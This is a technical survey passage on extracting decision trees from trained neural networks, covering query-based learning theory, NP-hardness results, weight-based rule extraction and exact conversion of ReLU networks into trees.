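A surrogate fitted to a model's outputs can miss a bias that those outputs do not show. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how several open-weight models internally represent a user's expertise. Gender, race and socioeconomic status affected this representation even where tests of the models' answers found no disparity. Directly altering the representation could change the answers, so the hidden difference might matter in other situations. A tree extracted from the original answers could have perfect fidelity and still not reveal this difference.

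*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines a similar problem that arises when researchers use an open language model to explain a closed one. Two models can make the same predictions but give different importance to parts of the input. The paper recommends validating a surrogate for the specific kind of explanation it will provide.

Queries to a commercial language model also cost money. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues show in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* that a learner can learn from very few labels if no path tests the same feature twice and the data have a regular, grid-like structure. Without these assumptions, it may need many more. Template slots are closer to a grid than most real data are.

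### What queries make possible

The sample-size formula applies to a tree that the learner has already found. It does not show how long it takes to find a tree, or whether the tree will be small enough to read. Theoretical work on these questions mostly uses yes/no features and measures a tree's size by its number of leaves, s.

In *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993), Bshouty showed how to learn decision trees exactly with membership and equivalence queries. The learner runs in time polynomial in the size of the smallest tree that computes the target, but it outputs a formula with three layers of ANDs and ORs rather than a tree. Craven thought such formulas might still be reasonably comprehensible. He was more concerned that matching a network exactly might require an enormous tree even when a small one would come close.

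Membership queries alone are not enough for PAC learning, although Craven concluded from Bshouty's result that they are. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that exact learning with membership and equivalence queries translates into PAC learning with membership queries and random examples, which replace the equivalence queries. A tree with 20 tests can represent the earlier network that returns "disease" for just one combination of 20 features, but a learner may need over a million membership queries to find that combination. If real patients nearly always have it, a single random patient would probably reveal it.

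An older algorithm by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler needs only random examples and works for any distribution. The tree it returns can have about n^(log s) leaves, where n is the number of features and s is the number of leaves in the target tree. Ignoring constants, 20 features and a 32-leaf target give 3.2 million leaves, which is more than the number of possible inputs.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, reduced the output to s leaves by using membership queries and assuming that inputs are uniformly distributed. Their method uses each feature's influence, the probability that redrawing its value at random changes the network's answer. A greedy learner that always tests the most influential feature may need about s^(log s) leaves before its tree is useful. Their algorithm instead considers a limited set of influential features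 at each node and searches for the best tree that starts with one of them.

The set can be limited because any tree can be pruned until every test has an influence of at least τ, which adds at most τ log₂ s to the error. If the network itself computes a tree with s leaves, at most (log₂ s)/τ features can have that much influence. For 32 leaves and an added error of 0.05, τ is 0.01 and the limit is 500 features. The heart-disease data has only 13 features, so the limit would not exclude any of them and is useful mainly in much larger problems.

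The guarantee holds even if no small tree computes the same function as the network. If the best tree with s leaves disagrees with the network on 8% of uniform inputs, the algorithm finds one that disagrees on at most 8% plus ε. This suits extraction, where nobody knows in advance whether a small tree can match the network. But in the four-input example, d has the most influence on uniform inputs, so the best single test under this guarantee would be on d, and that test fails on real data.

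For targets whose size is polynomial in n, the running time is n^(O(log log n)), slightly more than polynomial. *Open Problem* (2022) leaves open whether the same task has a fully polynomial algorithm. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) studies distributions with independent features, such as the ones Trepan samples from, and gives a larger, quasi-polynomial bound on running time. It also states that a 2023 result rules out polynomial-time learning under the uniform distribution, even with queries. However, a later account by researchers who work on these lower bounds describes that result as applying only to learners with random examples.

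A learner could test whether real inputs look uniform before relying on a guarantee for uniform inputs, though most real data would fail the test. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) presents such a "testable" learner for decision trees, but it takes (n/ε)^(O(log(s/ε))) time, so it loses most of the speed that Blanc and colleagues gained from queries. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) gives a reason. If a learning problem is hard with random examples when the target need not fit the model exactly, testable learning is also hard, even with queries.

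### Why a small faithful tree can be hard to find

Without an assumption about the distribution, queries may not be enough to find a small tree quickly. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) studies a learner that receives random examples from an arbitrary distribution and may make membership queries. Some tree with s leaves computes the target exactly, and the learner must return a tree with s leaves and a small constant error. The paper proves that this task is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast solutions to many problems that computer scientists believe have none.

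Their proof starts with a graph, a set of points with lines between some pairs. The target has one yes/no feature for each point and returns 1 only if the points marked yes are exactly the two ends of a line. A small tree can first test points from a set that touches every line, because if none of them is marked yes, the answer must be 0. A smaller set allows a smaller tree, but finding the smallest set is an NP-hard problem called vertex cover. Queries do not help, because anyone with the list of lines can answer them without knowing the smallest set.

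Koch and colleagues enlarge the target so that the size of this set clearly affects the size of the tree, and choose a distribution that concentrates on the inputs responsible for this effect. The problem remains hard even if the learner has complete descriptions of the target and the distribution, so reading every weight in a network would not remove the difficulty.

Under the uniform distribution, the basic graph target is trivial to approximate. A graph with twenty points has at most 190 lines, so at most 190 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs produce a 1. A single leaf that always returns 0 therefore has a fidelity above 99.98%. This is why Blanc and colleagues' algorithm does not contradict the hardness result.

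The problem remains hard even if the user accepts a tree somewhat larger than necessary. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, showed that finding a tree within any constant factor (such as two or ten) of the smallest size is still NP-hard. They combine several copies of the target so that a small unavoidable excess in tree size multiplies into a large one.

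| Result | Distribution | Target | Access | Output and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler | Any | Exactly a tree with s leaves | Random examples | A possibly huge tree, in n^(O(log s)) time |
| Bshouty | None needed for exact learning | Exactly a tree with s leaves | Membership and equivalence queries | A three-layer formula, in polynomial time |
| Blanc and colleagues | Uniform | Any yes/no function | Membership queries | A tree with s leaves, in almost polynomial time |
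| Koch and colleagues, 2023 | Any | Exactly a tree with s leaves | Membership queries and random examples | A tree with s leaves is NP-hard to find |
| Koch and colleagues, 2024 | Any | Exactly a tree with s leaves | Membership queries and random examples | A tree within a constant factor of s leaves is NP-hard to find |

These hardness results concern the worst case, and a network trained on patient records may be much easier to describe than a function built from a difficult graph. Craven pointed to a result by Kearns and Mansour on greedy learners such as C4.5. Slightly modified versions of these learners can reach any desired accuracy if, for every distribution of inputs, some available test does slightly better than chance. However, the tree may have to grow very large, and a user cannot easily check whether the condition holds for a real network.

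For very small trees, a learner can search exhaustively. Craven gives the example of T2, which finds the tree with two levels of tests and the fewest errors on a sample. Extending the search to d levels takes time proportional to nᵈ · m^(d−1) · log m for n features and m labelled examples. With 13 features and 10,000 examples, each extra level multiplies the time by 130,000.

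## Comparison with methods that read the network's weights and activations

Most of the extractors described so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach pedagogical. Decompositional methods read the network's weights and activations (the numbers its units output), and eclectic methods combine the two approaches. An extractor that has the weights can sometimes work out what the network does over a whole region of inputs without sampling from that region.

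### Rules for one unit at a time

Craven illustrates the idea with a one-unit network with five yes/no features. The features have weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the unit outputs 1 if the weights of the features that are present add up to more than 9. When x₁ and x₂ are present and x₅ is absent, the total is at least 10 whatever x₃ and x₄ are, so the output must be 1. It must also be 1 when x₁ and x₃ are present and x₅ is absent, and when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all present. These three rules match the unit on all 32 possible inputs.

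The earlier four-input unit, which returns 1 when a + b + c + 2d is at least 3, has four such rules. The output is 1 if a, b and c are all present, or if d is present with any one of them. The rules are exact, but three of them include d, even though changing d never affects the output on real data. Exact rules, like uniform queries, treat impossible inputs the same as real ones.

Each feature can be required, forbidden or left out, so n features allow 3ⁿ rules. For a single unit, the sign of each feature's weight shows whether requiring or forbidding that feature could help, which reduces the number of rules to 2ⁿ. With 20 features, that leaves about a million rules instead of 3.5 billion.

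For a network with hidden layers, a unit-by-unit extractor writes rules that predict each hidden unit from the units that feed it, then rules that predict the output from the hidden units. This works only if each hidden unit's activation is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Suppose a network returns "disease" when two hidden activations add up to more than 0.7. A patient who produces 0.4 in both units gets "disease", but an extractor that rounds both activations to 0 would predict "healthy". Craven noted that hidden units in trained networks often take such intermediate values.

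Some researchers changed the training so that the assumption would hold. Blasig's method, for example, pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6. The rules then describe the specially trained network, which may have learned something different from the network the user wanted to understand. The rule sets also tend to grow with the number of units, even when a larger network computes nothing more complicated.

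### A direct comparison with Trepan

MofN, an algorithm by Towell and Shavlik, shortens the search by grouping similar weights. Suppose a unit has weights of 7.1, 7.1, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 and needs a total above 4.5. Either of the first two features is enough alone, and so are any two of the other three. MofN therefore writes two rules, 1-of-{x₁, x₂} and 2-of-{x₃, x₄, x₅}. Before writing the rules, it replaces the weights in each group with their average, drops groups that don't affect the unit, and retrains the units' thresholds to compensate.

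Ordinary training may not leave the weights in clear groups. Craven's extension, MofN-sws, therefore adds a penalty during training, called soft weight-sharing, which fits a mixture of five Gaussians to the weights entering each unit and pulls the weights towards their centres.

Craven applied MofN-sws and Trepan to the same networks on two of his tasks. The networks were 87.0% accurate on NETtalk and 92.1% accurate on promoters.

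| Measure | NETtalk: MofN-sws | NETtalk: Trepan | Promoters: MofN-sws | Promoters: Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Conditions | 661.9 | 71.7 | 119.6 | 119.7 |

The difference in fidelity on promoters was statistically significant, and neither difference in accuracy was. The clearest difference is in size on NETtalk, where Trepan's trees had about a ninth as many conditions. (Another table in the thesis gives 616.1 instead of 661.9, probably because of transposed digits, but the ratio is still close to nine.)

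The networks were trained with a penalty designed for MofN-sws, which should have favoured that method but made little difference. Without the penalty, the promoter results were essentially the same, and the NETtalk rules were longer but just as accurate. The results are weak evidence about decompositional methods in general, because Craven tested only one and both tasks have only discrete features.

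### Checking a whole region at once

A rule applies to every input that meets its conditions, so queries about single inputs cannot prove that it holds unless they cover all of those inputs. The 52 unanimous answers that Trepan requires at a leaf are only evidence that exceptions make up less than about 5% of the inputs there.

A region check can prove the claim from the weights. For a single unit, this takes one sum, as in Craven's example, where the lowest possible total was 10. For networks with hidden layers, Gallant's method starts with an interval of allowed values for each input. It calculates the lowest and highest values each hidden unit could output and passes those intervals to the next layer. If the lowest possible final output is above the threshold, the rule holds throughout the region.

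The method may fail to confirm a true rule because it treats the hidden units as independent. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units output x and 1 − x, and the network returns "disease" when their sum exceeds 0.5. The sum is always 1, so the network always returns "disease". But the method uses only each unit's range, 0 to 1, which allows sums from 0 to 2, so it cannot confirm the rule. It can do so only for ranges of x narrower than 0.5, so the extractor needs three rules instead of one to cover all values of x.

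Thrun's validity interval analysis (1995) also works backwards from the output. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows. To test the rule in the example, it can start from the assumption that the total is at most 0.5 and check for a contradiction. Both x and 1 − x would then have to be at most 0.5, so x would have to be exactly 0.5. But the total is 1 when x is 0.5, which contradicts the assumption, so the rule holds.

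Thrun's method still treats the units within a layer as independent, so it misses some true rules. If x and y each lie between 0 and 1 and three hidden units output x, y and 2 − x − y, their total is always 2. The method cannot even confirm that the total exceeds 1.5, because the separate intervals allow all three outputs to be 0.

Craven thought validity interval analysis was perhaps the most general of the earlier rule-checking methods. It handles continuous features and requires only that a unit's output change continuously, and always in the same direction, as its weighted sum rises. He objected that Thrun had not combined it with an efficient search for rules and that it often produced overly specific rules.

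### Why Trepan dropped subset queries

*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem before Trepan. Its algorithm learned rules from training examples and queries, including "subset queries" about whole regions. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm was more efficient than conventional methods that search for rules.

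The oracle must do a region check to answer a subset query. Craven chose membership queries for Trepan because they are simpler, need less computation, work on almost any model and do not depend on a check that may confirm only overly specific rules. He also switched from rules to trees, partly because a tree gives an answer for every input. As a rule extractor adds rules, inputs that no rule covers yet become harder to find.

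As a result, Trepan cannot prove anything about a region, but such proofs also cover inputs that never occur. In the four-input example, the rule "if a is present, the output is 1" is true of every real case. A region check would reject it because the output is 0 when a is present and the other three features are absent. Thrun's method accepts linear constraints on the inputs, so a user who knew that a, b and c always agree could add that as a constraint, and the rule would pass. The constraint would exclude combinations that do not occur, much as a data model does.

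### Trees built from activations

Many modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is on when its weighted sum is positive, and it outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, built trees from these on–off states. They ran 55,000 training images of handwritten digits through networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units, recorded which units were on in each layer, and used CART to predict the digit from each layer's pattern. The table gives averages over three networks.

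| Hidden layer | Distinct patterns | Tests in the tree | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

Networks of this width had accuracies between 97.82% and 98.19%, depending on their depth. Mouton and Davel did not report fidelity, but these figures imply that the tenth-layer tree and its network agreed on at least about 95.6% of test images. The tree has nine tests, the fewest possible for ten digits, and by this layer treating the units as switches barely reduces accuracy.

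However, each test checks whether a certain hidden unit is on, which depends on 784 pixels and all the layers in between. To help the reader, Mouton and Davel show the average of the images that turn each unit on and the average of those that leave it off. These pictures show that one unit in the last layer turns on only for images of the digit zero. This would be harder with patient records, because an average patient may not resemble any real one.

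The patterns also show how the network groups its inputs, which queries cannot reveal. In the fifth layer of a narrower network, four oddly written 5s had the same pattern as 3,221 images of 3s. The network still classified all of its training images correctly, so its answers did not reveal this overlap.

### Exact conversion

A ReLU network can also be converted into a tree with perfect fidelity, because its output is a weighted sum of the inputs for any fixed set of active units. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, builds the tree by testing the units one at a time, starting with the first layer. Each test checks whether a weighted sum of the original inputs is positive, and the weights in later tests depend on the earlier results. Each leaf contains the linear formula that the network applies to the inputs that reach it. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves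 that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network.

Because these tests can follow sloping boundaries, the four-input unit needs only one of them, instead of seven single-feature tests.

A network with d hidden units produces a tree with up to 2ᵈ leaves, so a first layer of 64 units can alone produce 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Many branches are impossible to reach because their conditions contradict each other, for example by requiring x to be both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Removing these branches does not change the tree's output.

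In Aytekin's smallest example, a network with four hidden units approximates y = x². Removing impossible branches reduces the tree from 16 leaves to five, each with a straight-line formula. The formulas show that the network returns 0.88 at x = −1 and 0.64 at x = 1, so it has not learned that the curve is symmetrical. Above x = 1 the formula is 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 14.5 at x = 5 instead of 25. A tree learned from queries between −2.5 and 2.5, the range of the training data, could not have shown the error at x = 5.

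Pruning cannot always keep the tree small, because M units can represent a tree that has 2ᴹ leaves and uses weighted-sum tests (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*).

Exact conversion also works for control policies. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for networks with a single output unit, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) covers controllers that choose the action with the highest output. In the second paper's example, only one action can still have the highest output at a certain node, so the tree needs no further tests there.

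The method gives an exact, finite tree only if each unit's activation function consists of finitely many straight pieces. Smooth units, such as the logistic ones common in the 1990s, don't meet this condition, and Aytekin notes that a single one would give the tree infinitely many branches. A converter can approximate the curve with a few straight pieces, but then the tree is no longer exact.

### Keeping only the branches that data reach

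*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENTT, which builds only the branches that training examples reach. Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with ECDT, an earlier exact converter, on three small data sets. Running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units raised to the power 1.3 to 1.5 for RENTT and 19 for ECDT. By extrapolation, they estimate that for a network with 10,000 hidden units, RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory, while ECDT would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. They did not compare either converter with query-based trees.

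The shorter tree is exact only for patterns of active units that occur in the training data. An input with a new pattern has no branch until the program adds one, so RENTT, like Trepan, prioritizes regions that contain data.

The tree can still be far too large to read. A RENTT tree for the digit networks that Mouton and Davel studied would need at least 54,739 leaves, almost one per training image, because the images produce that many patterns in the first layer alone. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees are about as complex as the networks, so they summarise the leaf formulas as feature-importance scores instead of asking people to read the trees.

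They also applied existing importance methods to both a network and its equivalent tree. The scores from one method, BreakDown, differed between the two by more than 200% on several classification tasks. They took this as evidence that such methods depend on how a model is built. But BreakDown uses only a model's outputs, so its scores for two models that give the same output for every input should differ only by sampling noise. A difference this large suggests that the two models returned their outputs in different forms, or that BreakDown's altered inputs reached branches missing from the tree.

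### What access to the weights adds

Queries have the advantage when the user can't see inside the model or wants a short description of it. They work on a commercial model that is available only through an interface, and the extracted tree can be limited to 31 tests whether the network has ten units or ten thousand.

The weights are most useful for finding rare behaviour. The network described earlier returns "disease" for just one combination of 20 features. If it is a single unit, its weights and threshold reveal that combination immediately, without a long series of queries. If it has several layers, finding the combination from the weights is much harder.

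A user with access to the weights could extract a small tree with queries and then use the weights to check its most important leaves. If the tree uses only single-feature tests, each leaf covers a range of values for each feature, and validity interval analysis can start from such a region. If the check fails, the user could split the region and try again, or look for an input in it that the network classifies differently from the leaf. If that input describes an impossible patient, the user could add a constraint to exclude such patients and repeat the check.
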